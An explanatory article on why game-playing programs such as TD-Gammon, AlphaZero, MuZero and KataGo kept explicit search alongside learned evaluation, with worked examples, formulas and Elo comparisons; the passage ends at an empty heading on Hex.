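# Why game-playing AI kept explicit search after it learned to evaluate

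## Search and evaluation in game-playing programs

A game-playing program chooses moves in a game such as chess, Go, backgammon or poker. Most strong programs have two parts: a search procedure, which generates possible continuations of the game and compares them, and an evaluation, which estimates how good a position is for each side. For decades, chess programmers wrote their evaluations by hand, using rules they took from expert players. Programs now mostly learn their evaluations, either from recorded games or by playing against themselves. The search in most of the strongest programs is still a hand-written algorithm.

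### The game tree

Programmers describe a game as a tree. The current position is the root, every legal move is a branch to a new position, and every reply is a branch from there, until the game ends in a win, a draw or a loss. If the game has no dice or hidden cards, each position has a fixed result under perfect play. In principle, a program could find that result by working backward from the ends of the tree.

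The game tree of chess is too large to search exhaustively. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by White and one by Black give roughly 10^3 possibilities, and a game of 40 such pairs has 10^120 variations. Even a computer that examined a billion billion variations per second would need 10^102 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. A dictionary with the right move for every position is also impractical, since Shannon estimated that chess has around 10^43 positions.

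Go has even more possible positions and move sequences than chess. Players place stones on the 361 points of a 19 by 19 grid, so the first two turns allow 361 × 360 = 129,960 sequences, compared with 20 × 20 = 400 in chess. The first fifty stones can be placed in more than 10^120 ways, and a normal game lasts much longer. Each point is empty, black or white, which gives 3^361 or about 10^172 arrangements, including some that the rules forbid.

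### Minimax and evaluation

A practical program therefore stops after a certain number of moves and puts an estimate on each position where it stops. Minimax is the rule for carrying these estimates back to the root. Suppose that White can play A or B, that Black has two replies to each, and that the program has scored the four resulting positions from White's side:

| White's move | After Black's first reply | After Black's second reply | Value of the move |
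|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | +6 | −2 |
| B | +3 | +1 | +1 |

Black will choose the reply with the lowest number, so A is worth −2 and B is worth +1, and White should play B. Black has no reason to allow the +6 position, the best in the table for White. A ply is one move by one player, so this is a two-ply search. A deeper search repeats the same step, taking the maximum where White moves and the minimum where Black moves.

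If the program in this example examines B first and then finds the −2 under A, it can skip the rest of A, because no other reply by Black could make A better than B. Alpha-beta search saves work by applying this shortcut throughout the tree, and it gives the same move as full minimax.

The estimates come from an evaluation function, written f(P) for a position P. Shannon's example for chess counts several features for each side, subtracts Black's count from White's, multiplies each difference by a weight and adds up the results. The main weights are these:

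| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| King | 200 |
| Queen | 9 |
| Rook | 5 |
| Bishop or knight | 3 |
| Pawn | 1 |
| Weakness in the pawns (doubled, backward or isolated) | −0.5 |
| Each legal move available | 0.1 |

The king's weight is larger than all the other terms combined, so checkmate decides the score. If White has an extra knight and five more legal moves but is down two pawns, the formula gives 3 + 0.5 − 2 = +1.5. Shannon called the coefficients 0.5 and 0.1 rough estimates and offered the whole formula only as an illustration.

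Two of Shannon's remarks explain why such a formula needs search. In Nim, where players remove matches from piles, a short binary calculation shows exactly which positions are lost. A program with that formula plays perfectly by trying each legal move once and choosing the best result, without looking further ahead. Chess has no known formula of this kind. An approximate evaluation is also badly wrong in the middle of an exchange. When White captures a queen, it puts White nine points ahead until Black recaptures. Shannon therefore proposed applying f(P) only to quiet positions and using search to handle captures and threats.

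In later work, the value of a position is the expected result of the game from there. If a win counts +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, a position that leads to a win half the time, a draw 30% of the time and a loss 20% of the time has a value of +0.3. A learned evaluation is an estimate of value, or of how good a move is, that comes from data rather than a hand-written formula. A policy gives each legal move a probability. Shannon had proposed a similar hand-written function, which would rate checks, captures and attacks highly to decide which moves to explore further.

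A raw network is a trained neural network that picks its move without search. If it has a policy, it can play the most probable move. If it produces only values, the program scores the position after each legal move and plays the move that scores best. Researchers usually count this as play without look-ahead, since the program doesn't consider the opponent's replies. Self-play is training on games that a program plays against itself.

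### Four meanings of "search"

Writers on AI use the word "search" for at least four different things:

- A procedure that programmers wrote and that runs before every move. Minimax is one example. AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program for chess, shogi and Go, and Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, both run procedures of this sort.
- A procedure that runs only during training. It analyses positions slowly and produces data, a network learns to reproduce its answers, and the finished network then plays alone.
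- A computation that a network has learned to do inside itself. Training may produce weights that work through moves and replies in the network's internal numbers, although no programmer wrote such a step.
- Reasoning written out as text. A language model can go through candidate moves and likely replies in words before it gives its answer. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, list "search" and "thinking" among the names for test-time compute, which is computation spent while a model answers and not while it trains.

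Below, "explicit search" and "search" mean the hand-written procedure that runs before every move, unless otherwise stated. A program can search both in training and in play, as AlphaZero does. The difference between these two uses matters most for claims that a program plays "without search", because much of its skill may still come from a search that produced its training data.

### Elo ratings

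Researchers compare programs by playing matches between them, and they usually report the outcome in Elo, a rating scale that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½.

| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|
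| 100 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |

A program that scores 76 points in 100 games may have won 76 and lost 24, or won 52 and drawn 48, because the score combines wins and draws. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only among players who have met the same opponents under similar conditions. Two programs rated 3,000 on different lists may not be equally strong.

### From Shannon to TD-Gammon

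Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, described two ways to search. Type A looks at every variation to a fixed depth. Shannon expected it to be slow and weak. Three moves by each side give about 10^9 positions, which would take more than 16 minutes per move even at one microsecond per position. Type B follows forcing lines further, stops only in quiet positions and skips moves that look pointless. In both designs a person writes the evaluation, and Shannon thought the main weakness of such a machine was that it "will not learn by mistakes". A second program might adjust the evaluation's coefficients according to the results of games, but the self-improvement methods Shannon knew of did not seem very practical.

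Arthur Samuel combined search with learned evaluation in a checkers program for the IBM 704. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) reported that a program could learn in eight or ten hours of machine time to play better than the person who wrote it. The program searched at least three plies ahead in the opening, went further when captures were pending, and carried the scores back by minimax. It evaluated positions with a weighted sum of features such as piece advantage and mobility. Samuel supplied 38 features beyond piece advantage. The program used 16 of them at a time, set their weights itself, and replaced those that seemed to contribute least.

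The weights came partly from self-play between two copies of the program, Alpha and Beta. Beta kept its weights for a whole game while Alpha adjusted its own after every move, and when Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's weights. For each adjustment, the program compared the score stored at its previous move with the score that search now gave the current position. If the later score was higher, the earlier estimate had probably been too low, so the program gave more weight to the features in its favour. The program thus used search to improve its evaluation. Samuel pointed out that a perfect version of this scheme would be equivalent to looking ahead to the end of the game every time.

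Samuel's 1967 sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, described better ways of combining the features and a search that used alpha-beta. With eight moves per position and the moves in ideal order, the search could reach ten plies in about five minutes by examining about 66,000 positions. Full minimax to that depth would need about 10^9 positions and over 1,000 hours. The world champion, W. F. Hellman, still beat the program in all four of their postal games in 1965, though a hurried game over the board ended in a draw. Samuel wrote, "Lacking an ideal board evaluation scheme, tree searching still occupies a central role".

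Chess programmers mostly used hand-written evaluations and made their programs stronger by making them search faster. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, examined over one hundred million positions per second, as Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note.

Backgammon does not allow this. Each roll of the dice has 21 possible outcomes, with about 20 legal moves for each, so the tree grows by a factor of several hundred at every ply, against 30 to 40 in chess. Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, put the effort into the evaluation. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, described a neural network that started from random weights and chose the moves for both sides in its training games. After each move the following rule changed the weights w:

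w(t+1) − w(t) = α [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] × Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k), summed over k = 1 to t

Y(t) is the network's estimate of the result at step t, and α is a small constant that sets the speed of learning. The gradient ∇Y(k) measures how much each weight affected the estimate at step k, and λ, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly the correction applies to earlier positions. Each estimate moves towards the one that follows it, and the last moves towards the actual result of the game. This rule needs only the next position in the game to produce a target, whereas Samuel's program had to search several plies.

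After training on 200,000 games, a network given only the positions of the checkers matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program. Neurogammon had learned from expert games using hand-designed features. When Tesauro added those features to the new network, it surpassed all previous backgammon programs. TD-Gammon therefore learned its evaluation, but it still used some hand-designed inputs.

The network's estimates were commonly wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which seems too inaccurate for master play. Tesauro explained that the positions a player chooses between on a given turn are very similar, so their errors are also similar and largely cancel when the positions are compared.

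Search came back with version 2.0, which looked two plies ahead and so took the opponent's replies into account. Later versions went to three plies. The match results improved over the same period:

| Version | Opponents | Games | Net result in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Robertie, Magriel and Davis | 51 | −13 |
| 2.0, with two-ply search | several top players | 38 | −7 |
| 2.1 | Robertie | 40 | −1 |

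These figures don't isolate the effect of search, because version 2.0 had also trained for much longer, the opponents differed and backgammon results depend heavily on dice. Kit Woolsey, a leading backgammon analyst, judged TD-Gammon far better than humans in unclear positions that call for judgement, but weaker in technical ones where a human can calculate the right play. Tesauro expected a three-ply search to remove many of its endgame errors. *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002) reports that the program's positional judgement rivalled that of human experts without look-ahead, and that it played better than the best humans with a shallow look-ahead.

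Tesauro saw TD-Gammon as using computing power for long training in advance, whereas the chess programs used it for deep search during play. Most programmers kept search even as networks and computers grew. AlphaZero learned both a policy and a value, and still searches before each move. Stockfish replaced its hand-written evaluation with a small network but kept alpha-beta search. Athénan, a more recent program, uses a form of minimax with a learned evaluation and has won 57 gold medals at the Computer Olympiad, according to *Minibal* (Cohen-Solal and Cazenave, 2026). Shannon and Samuel had relied on search because their evaluations were crude. Learned networks are far more accurate than those hand-written formulas, so why did most programs keep search?

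## How AlphaZero combines tree search with a neural network

Before each move, AlphaZero runs a tree search guided by a neural network and uses the result to choose its move. During training, the network also learns from the results of these searches.

DeepMind first developed the method for Go. AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned at first from human games and evaluated positions partly by playing them out quickly to the end. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used neither human games nor these quick playouts. It started from random play and learned only from games against itself, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explained in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). Silver, Hubert and colleagues extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*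 (2017), and named the general version AlphaZero.

### How the search chooses a move

AlphaZero's network takes a position s and returns a policy p and a value v. The value ranges from −1 to +1, from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. In chess the policy covers 4,672 conceivable moves, so the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest.

The search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree one path at a time. For each move a from each position s in the tree, the program stores three numbers:

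- P(s, a), the prior, which is the probability that the network's policy gives to the move.
- N(s, a), the number of times the search has followed the move.
- Q(s, a), the average of all the evaluations that the search has made after following the move.

One pass down the tree and back is a simulation. It has four steps:

1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest score at each position until it arrives at a position that is not yet in the tree.
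2. Expansion: it adds this position to the tree and creates an entry for each legal move, with N = 0 and Q = 0.
3. Evaluation: it runs the network once on the new position. The policy supplies the priors for the new entries, and v is the estimate of the result. If the game is over, the program uses the actual result.
4. Backup: it goes back up the path, adds 1 to N for every move on it and includes the new estimate in each Q. The sign of the estimate changes at every level, because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.

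The name "Monte Carlo" comes from older programs, which evaluated a new position by playing random or nearly random moves until the game ended. AlphaZero's value estimate replaces these playouts.

The selection score comes from a formula known as PUCT:

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Σ N(s, b) is the total number of visits to all the moves b from position s, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The term after Q is a bonus for moves that the search has rarely tried and to which the network gives a high prior probability. A move's bonus shrinks each time the search follows it and grows slowly while the search follows other moves. The search therefore depends mostly on the priors at first and on the average values Q later.

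When the simulations run out, the program uses visit counts to choose a move at the root. It plays each move with probability proportional to N^(1/τ), where N is the move's visit count and the temperature τ controls randomness. With τ = 1, the probabilities are proportional to the counts. As τ approaches zero, the program always plays the most visited move, as AlphaZero does in matches. Visit counts are more reliable than Q, since a move with a single visit can have a high average because of one mistaken evaluation. A move gets many visits only if its average stays high as the search goes deeper.

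### An example with three moves

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, and the network gives them priors of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. Let c = 1. Before the first simulation all visit counts are zero, which would make every bonus zero, so we add 1 to the total under the square root. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) uses the same form of AlphaZero's rule. All values are from the point of view of the player choosing the move.

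| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move followed | New evaluation | New Q of that move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | A | −0.2 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.21 | B | −0.1 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.26 | A | −0.4 | −0.30 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | C | +0.5 | +0.50 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.67 | C | +0.3 | +0.40 |
| 6 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.52 | C | +0.4 | +0.40 |

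In simulation 3, A has one visit and the total is two, so its score is −0.2 + 0.60 × √3 / 2 = 0.32. The position after A is already in the tree, so the search picks a reply by the opponent and evaluates the resulting position. The result is worse than the first estimate, and A's average drops to −0.30. C now has the highest score, although the search has not tried it yet. C's first evaluation is good, and the next two simulations test it against the opponent's replies.

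The final visit counts are 2 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C, so the program plays C, the move with the lowest prior. AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move in training, far more than the six here, and with that many the program could look for a refutation of C.

AlphaZero's backup step passes up the average value of all the replies it has examined, whereas the minimax rule that Shannon and Samuel used passes up the value of the best reply. The search visits good replies more often, so the average moves towards the minimax value as the search grows. Silver and colleagues suggested that averaging particularly suits neural networks, because a network's errors tend to cancel in the average over a large subtree, while minimax can carry the largest error to the root.

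### How search trains the network

In the example, the search turned priors of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 into visit shares of 0.33, 0.17 and 0.50. AlphaZero trains its network to give the second set of numbers when it next sees such a position. The training data come from self-play, in which the program searches before every move for both sides. For each position it stores the visit shares π and, once the game is over, the result z (+1, 0 or −1) from the point of view of the player to move. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce this loss:

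l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the value. The second is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the network's policy p equals the visit shares π. The third is a small penalty on large weights, scaled by k, which helps keep the network from fitting its training data too closely. If the network had estimated v = 0.1 in the example and the player won, the value term would be 0.9² = 0.81. The policy term would be 1.35 with the old priors and 1.01 if the network matched the visit shares exactly.

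The improved network then guides the next searches, whose visit counts become new training targets. Training uses no human games, and the network's weights start out random. The only outside information about good play is each game's result, which the rules determine.

A loop like this can keep missing a good move if the network gives it a prior near zero, because the search may then never try it. During self-play, AlphaZero therefore mixes random noise into the priors at the root, with a weight of 25%. AlphaGo Zero also sampled the first 30 moves of each game in proportion to their visit counts, to vary its training games.

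In AlphaGo Zero, each new network had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the best network so far before it could produce training games. AlphaZero dropped this test and updated a single network continually. For chess, training took nine hours and 44 million games, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips (TPUs) playing the games and 64 newer ones updating the network.

### Why the loop counts as policy improvement

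In reinforcement learning, a policy improvement step turns one policy into another with an expected result at least as good. If the final Q values in the example are accurate, a player who follows the original priors can expect 0.60 × (−0.3) + 0.25 × (−0.1) + 0.15 × 0.4 = −0.145, while one who follows the visit shares can expect +0.083. Silver and colleagues described MCTS as a "policy improvement operator" because its choices are usually much stronger than the network's own. AlphaGo Zero's raw network rated about 2,100 Elo below the full program. Training copies the improvement into the network, and the next search uses the improved network.

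Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, independently developed the same idea and called it expert iteration. The expert is a slow tree search, and the apprentice is a fast network that learns to imitate it. The apprentice then guides the expert's next searches, which makes them stronger. Anthony et al. tested the method on 9 by 9 Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board.

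In experiments by Anthony and colleagues, an apprentice network trained on a plain MCTS expert won 87 of 162 games against that expert, roughly matching it. When the apprentice guided the search, the search won 97% of its games against the plain version. Running the network halved the search's speed, but the guidance far more than made up for the lost speed, since a plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of its games against the original. The team also compared networks trained on visit shares with networks trained on only the expert's chosen move. Both predicted the expert's moves about equally well, but the one trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo stronger. The team attributed this to visit shares penalising a mistake less when two moves are nearly equal.

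The final program started with no knowledge of Hex beyond the rules. It won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former Computer Olympiad champion, when both used 10,000 simulations per move. A newer and considerably stronger version of MoHex was unavailable for comparison, and the games used a smaller board than tournaments do.

A more mathematical account of why visit counts work came later. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that the visit shares approximate the solution to a standard kind of optimisation problem. The problem is to find the policy y that maximises

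Σ q(a) y(a) − λ × KL(p, y)

where q(a) is the search's average for move a and p is the network's policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far y is from p. The first part rewards moves with high averages, and the second keeps the answer close to the network's policy. The weight λ equals c√N / (m + N) for N simulations and m legal moves, so it shrinks as the search grows. With few simulations the answer stays near the priors, and with many it follows the search's own averages. PUCT's designers had not derived their formula from this problem, but each simulation that follows it moves the visit shares in the direction of the solution.

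The approximation is poor with few simulations. In the three-move example, the exact solution gives C about 66% and A about 21%, while their visit shares are 50% and 33%. The shares lag because A received its two visits before the search revealed how good C was, and the program cannot take visits back. Grill and colleagues replaced the visit shares with the exact solution in MuZero, a later DeepMind program. On the Atari video game *Ms. Pac-Man*, the change helped greatly at 5 simulations per move, mainly because it gave the network a better training target. The two versions performed similarly from about 24 simulations per move.

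### What is hand-written and what MuZero learned

AlphaZero learns its priors and values. Programmers wrote the rest of the search: the rules of the game, the four steps of a simulation, the PUCT formula and the choice of move by visit counts. They also chose the training loss and designed the network, with inputs and outputs arranged to match the squares of the board. They set the amount of noise according to the typical number of legal moves. AlphaZero has no opening book, no table of piece values and no instructions about which captures to examine.

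MuZero also learned a substitute for the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, gave it three learned functions:

- The representation function h turns the board, or recent frames of a video game, into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible move, and returns the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
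- The prediction function f takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does.

To search, MuZero applies h once to the current position and then uses g wherever AlphaZero would use the rules. In training, it applies g to five successive moves from a finished game, then adjusts all three functions so that their predictions match the search's visit shares, the results and the rewards at those steps. The hidden states need not contain enough information to reconstruct the board.

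| Part of the search | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Priors and values | Learned | Learned |
| Position after a move | Rules of the game | Learned |
| Legal moves | Rules of the game | Rules at the root, learned below it |
| End of the game | Rules of the game | Learned |
| Selection formula, expansion, backup and choice by visit counts | Hand-written | Hand-written |

MuZero still uses the PUCT selection formula, with a factor that grows slowly with the number of visits, from 1.25 at the start to about 1.29 after 800. It matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. In Go, MuZero trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds per move, yet its learned model performed as well as AlphaZero's exact rules in searches of up to 10 seconds.

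MuZero also set a record on a collection of 57 Atari games, where the value of search was less clear. More simulations during play improved its scores only slightly, and the gain stopped at around 100. Search mattered more during training. On *Ms. Pac-Man*, networks that trained with more simulations per move improved faster, even though all of them were evaluated with 50. Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a version with Q-learning, a standard method that needs no search. It learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score, but it also played without search, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. In *Muesli*, Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021) later matched MuZero's Atari results with a policy network that acts without deep search and uses a learned model only to aid training.

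### Gumbel MuZero and small search budgets

A search with fewer simulations than legal moves is not guaranteed to improve the policy. Danihelka and colleagues gave a counterexample in which three moves have true values of 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling a move from these probabilities gives an expected value of 0.2. A search that uses two simulations to examine the two most probable moves misses the third, so its expected value is 0. A network trained on the results of this search would become worse.

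The solution, Gumbel MuZero, changes how the search picks moves to examine at the root. For each move, the program adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of the move's probability, then takes the moves with the highest totals. This is equivalent to drawing moves at random according to the policy, without drawing any move twice. In the counterexample, two draws include the third move about 49% of the time. If the final choice depends mostly on the values, the expected result rises from 0.2 to about 0.49.

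With a larger budget, the program compares the selected moves in a knockout procedure called Sequential Halving. A search with 200 simulations might start with 16 moves and divide the simulations equally over four rounds, dropping the worse half after each round. The program then chooses a move using the same random numbers, the network's probabilities and the values from the search. Danihelka and colleagues proved that this choice is at least as good on average as the network's policy if the values are correct. The program also computes the training target from the search's values instead of from visit counts, and gives unvisited moves an estimate of the position's overall value.

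On a 9 by 9 Go board, Gumbel MuZero learned reliably when it trained with two simulations per move, while MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer. Every program in this comparison used 800 simulations when it played for a rating, so the result is about how much search training needs. With 400 simulations per move, Gumbel MuZero performed about as well as MuZero in chess, and as well or better in full-size Go. Gumbel MuZero replaced several of AlphaZero's hand-written rules with others that have a clearer justification, but its search is still a hand-written algorithm that runs before every move.

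### The matches against Stockfish and Elmo

AlphaZero became famous through its matches against the strongest conventional programs of the time: Stockfish, winner of the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship, and Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion. Both used alpha-beta search with many game-specific refinements. Stockfish's evaluation was a weighted sum of hand-written features, like Shannon's formula but far more detailed. In December 2017 DeepMind reported 100-game matches. A year later, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported a longer match against Stockfish under different conditions.

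| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's average score per game | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Rating gap implied by the score | about 100 Elo | about 50 Elo |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's processor threads | 64 | 44 |
| Stockfish's memory for analysed positions | 1 GB | 32 GB |
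| Positions per second, AlphaZero | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Positions per second, Stockfish | 70 million | 60 million |

In shogi, AlphaZero won 90 games, drew 2 and lost 8 against Elmo in 2017, and won 91.2% of its games against Elmo in 2018. In the 2017 match it examined 40,000 positions per second, roughly a thousandth of Elmo's 35 million. AlphaZero's network takes much longer to evaluate a position than a hand-written formula does, but the network's priors direct the search to a small number of promising moves. Shannon's type B search also aimed to examine only promising moves, but it used hand-written rules to choose them.

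Chess programmers objected to the conditions of the 2017 match between AlphaZero and Stockfish. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, called the time limit and settings strange in a Chess.com statement that Pineta reposted in *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*. Stockfish's developers had put much effort into making it spend extra time on critical moves, but the fixed minute per move made that work useless. The version used was a year old, and its developers had never properly tested it with so many threads. A contributor to the forum thread *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong* criticised the memory setting. Stockfish stores positions to avoid analysing them again, and at 70 million positions per second it would overwrite 1 GB of storage about once a second.

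The 2018 match addressed most of these complaints. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, Stockfish ran with its settings from the 2016 championship final, including tables of perfect play for endings with up to six pieces. AlphaZero also won extra matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with a strong opening book. Its margin per game in the main match was about half that of 2017, but the two matches differed in too many ways to attribute this to any single change. The hardware was still hard to compare because AlphaZero used four TPUs in addition to 44 processor cores.

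Silver and colleagues argued in 2017 that AlphaZero's results cast doubt on the belief that alpha-beta search is inherently better for chess. AlphaZero's playing strength also rose faster than Stockfish's when both had more thinking time. But the programs differed in both evaluation and search, so matches between them cannot show which difference mattered more. They also cannot show how much AlphaZero's play depended on search, since both programs searched before every move. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built to reproduce AlphaZero's chess results, won the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2019, and the leading alpha-beta programs soon adopted neural networks too.

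## The same network with and without search

AlphaZero's matches against Stockfish could not isolate the effect of search. A more direct test keeps a trained network fixed and changes only the search. This is an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and measures the effect.

### AlphaGo Zero without its search

Silver and colleagues ran this experiment on the largest version of AlphaGo Zero, which had trained for 40 days. One player used the network to guide a search of 5 seconds per move. The other used the same network but simply played the move with the highest probability in its policy. Both entered a tournament with earlier programs:

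| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's raw network | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating was 2,130 points higher with search than without it. Under the Elo formula, the raw network's expected score against the version with search is 1 / (1 + 10^(2130/400)) = 0.0000047, or about one win in 211,000 games. The raw network was still a strong player, with a rating close to that of AlphaGo Fan, which used search and had beaten a professional.

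The team also measured how much a better network helps by training several designs on the same self-play games and giving each one AlphaGo Zero's search. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's type of network with a residual network, which is easier to train when it has many layers, added over 600 Elo. Combining the policy and value networks into one added about another 600. Together, the two changes added a little more than half as much Elo as search did.

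Besides lacking search, the raw player chose moves by policy alone and didn't use the network's value estimate. It also ran the network once per move, while a 5-second search runs it thousands of times. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a much larger network would have played without search, given the same computing time.

### Why the gap should not be read literally

A statistical program estimated the ratings from the results of the whole tournament, not from 211,000 games between the two versions, so the size of the gap depends partly on the players rated between them. Lopsided results are a weak basis for such estimates. For example, a smaller version of AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0, which is consistent with any gap above roughly 600 points.

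Elo also assumes that strength is transitive, so if A is 400 points above B and B is 400 above C, A should score 99% against C. Programs that learn from self-play may break this assumption because each version learns to beat opponents much like itself. Silver and colleagues included the matches against the human players Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in their calculation to keep "self-play bias" from making the ratings unrealistically high. Those matches tie the middle of the scale to human play, but the top rating of 5,185 isn't based directly on any result against a human.

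Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) demonstrated the problem with ELF OpenGo, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go. They rated successive versions of their network by playing each one against the version before it. Including twice as many versions raised the final network's rating, although the network itself was the same. The ratings also did not show a period in which the network got worse, which a tournament between all the versions revealed.

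*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports a direct match that gives a smaller but more reliable estimate of the gap. The match used KataGo, a leading open-source Go program that combines a network with MCTS. A strong KataGo network without search won 27 of 3,200 games against an older KataGo network that used 1,600 visits per move, where a visit is roughly one simulation. This puts the network without search about 823 Elo behind. The two players used different networks, so the match does not isolate the effect of search, but 27 wins are enough to estimate the gap between them to within about 100 points.

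To compare the raw network with human players, the researchers still needed a chain:

1. ELF OpenGo, with about 80,000 simulations per move, had won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. The researchers assumed that it would beat the best human at least 90% of the time, which gave it a rating of at least 4,245.
2. A later ELF OpenGo network was about 150 points stronger, and the older KataGo network was roughly its equal. This put the older KataGo network at 4,395 with 80,000 visits.
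3. Reducing its search to 1,600 visits would cost it about 834 points, by extrapolation from other matches.
4. The raw network was another 823 points lower, at about 2,738, the level of a weak professional.

The first step is an assumption, because 20 wins out of 20 show only that the win rate is at least about 83%, with 95% confidence. But the conclusion agrees with separate evidence from an online Go server, where slightly weaker KataGo networks playing without search ranked among the top 100 European players.

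### What each doubling of search adds

Changing the amount of search in small steps avoids most of these problems, because the opponents are close enough in strength for both to win some games. Tian and colleagues played their final network against itself and gave one side twice as many simulations, starting with 1,600 against 800. The side with more search won 80–90% of its games as White, a gain of about 250–400 Elo. As Black it won 55–75%, or 35–200 Elo, and the advantage almost disappeared at the largest budgets. In Go, White receives 7.5 extra points for moving second, and Tian and colleagues suspected that this limited Black's results.

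Using one network for both sides may exaggerate the benefit, since the player with more search also examines the lines its opponent examined. The team therefore repeated the test with two different networks, and doubling the search still added about 200 Elo.

KataGo shows a similar rate over a wider range. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) extends the earlier KataGo ratings to 4,096 visits:

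| KataGo's search per move | Estimated Elo | Gain per doubling since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,738 | – |
| 8 | 3,063 | 108 |
| 512 | 4,500 | 240 |
| 4,096 | 5,124 | 208 |

The average gain is about 200 points per doubling. The best human player was rated 3,845 at the time of the first estimates, so search raised the same network from weak professional strength to far above any human. A better network can also replace much of the search. In the 2024 tests, an experimental KataGo network with a different design needed 65,536 visits to reach a rating of 3,974, while a stronger network reached 3,951 with 64 visits.

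The returns from search diminish faster in chess. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small AlphaZero-style network for two and a half days on eight graphics processors and tested it against Stockfish 13, whose search he limited to fixed numbers of positions:

| Simulations per move | Elo | Gain per doubling since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – |
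| 100 | 2,456 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 41 |

Each rating comes from 100 games. Matches against a second Stockfish setting gave ratings that differed by 59 points without search and by 128 points at 100 simulations, but by only 4 in the largest search. The larger searches examined several lines in parallel, which makes each simulation slightly less useful. In a separate test with a fixed opponent, Braun estimated a gain of about 81 Elo per doubling.

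Draws may explain part of the decline. Of the 100 games behind each rating, the network drew 24 without search and 56 with 100,000 simulations, and a player cannot gain much rating from opponents who keep drawing. At moderate budgets, more simulations also still changed many of the moves chosen. A 600-simulation search chose the same move as a 10,000-simulation search in only 72% of positions.

Braun then trained a network with about a thirteenth as many parameters on positions from the larger network's self-play. With 100,000 simulations, the small network reached 2,873, about the same as the large one with 1,000. More search made up for the weaker network, but it took a hundred times as many simulations.

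Leela Chess Zero's networks play well even without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes one of them, BT4, as grandmaster level when it uses only its policy. BT4 won all five games against a human rated over 2,100, although that opponent was well below grandmaster strength. Leela's developers still use search in competition. According to *Chessformer* (2026), versions of the full engine with a newer network finished ahead of Stockfish and other engines in several elite tournaments.

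### Trading training for search in Hex

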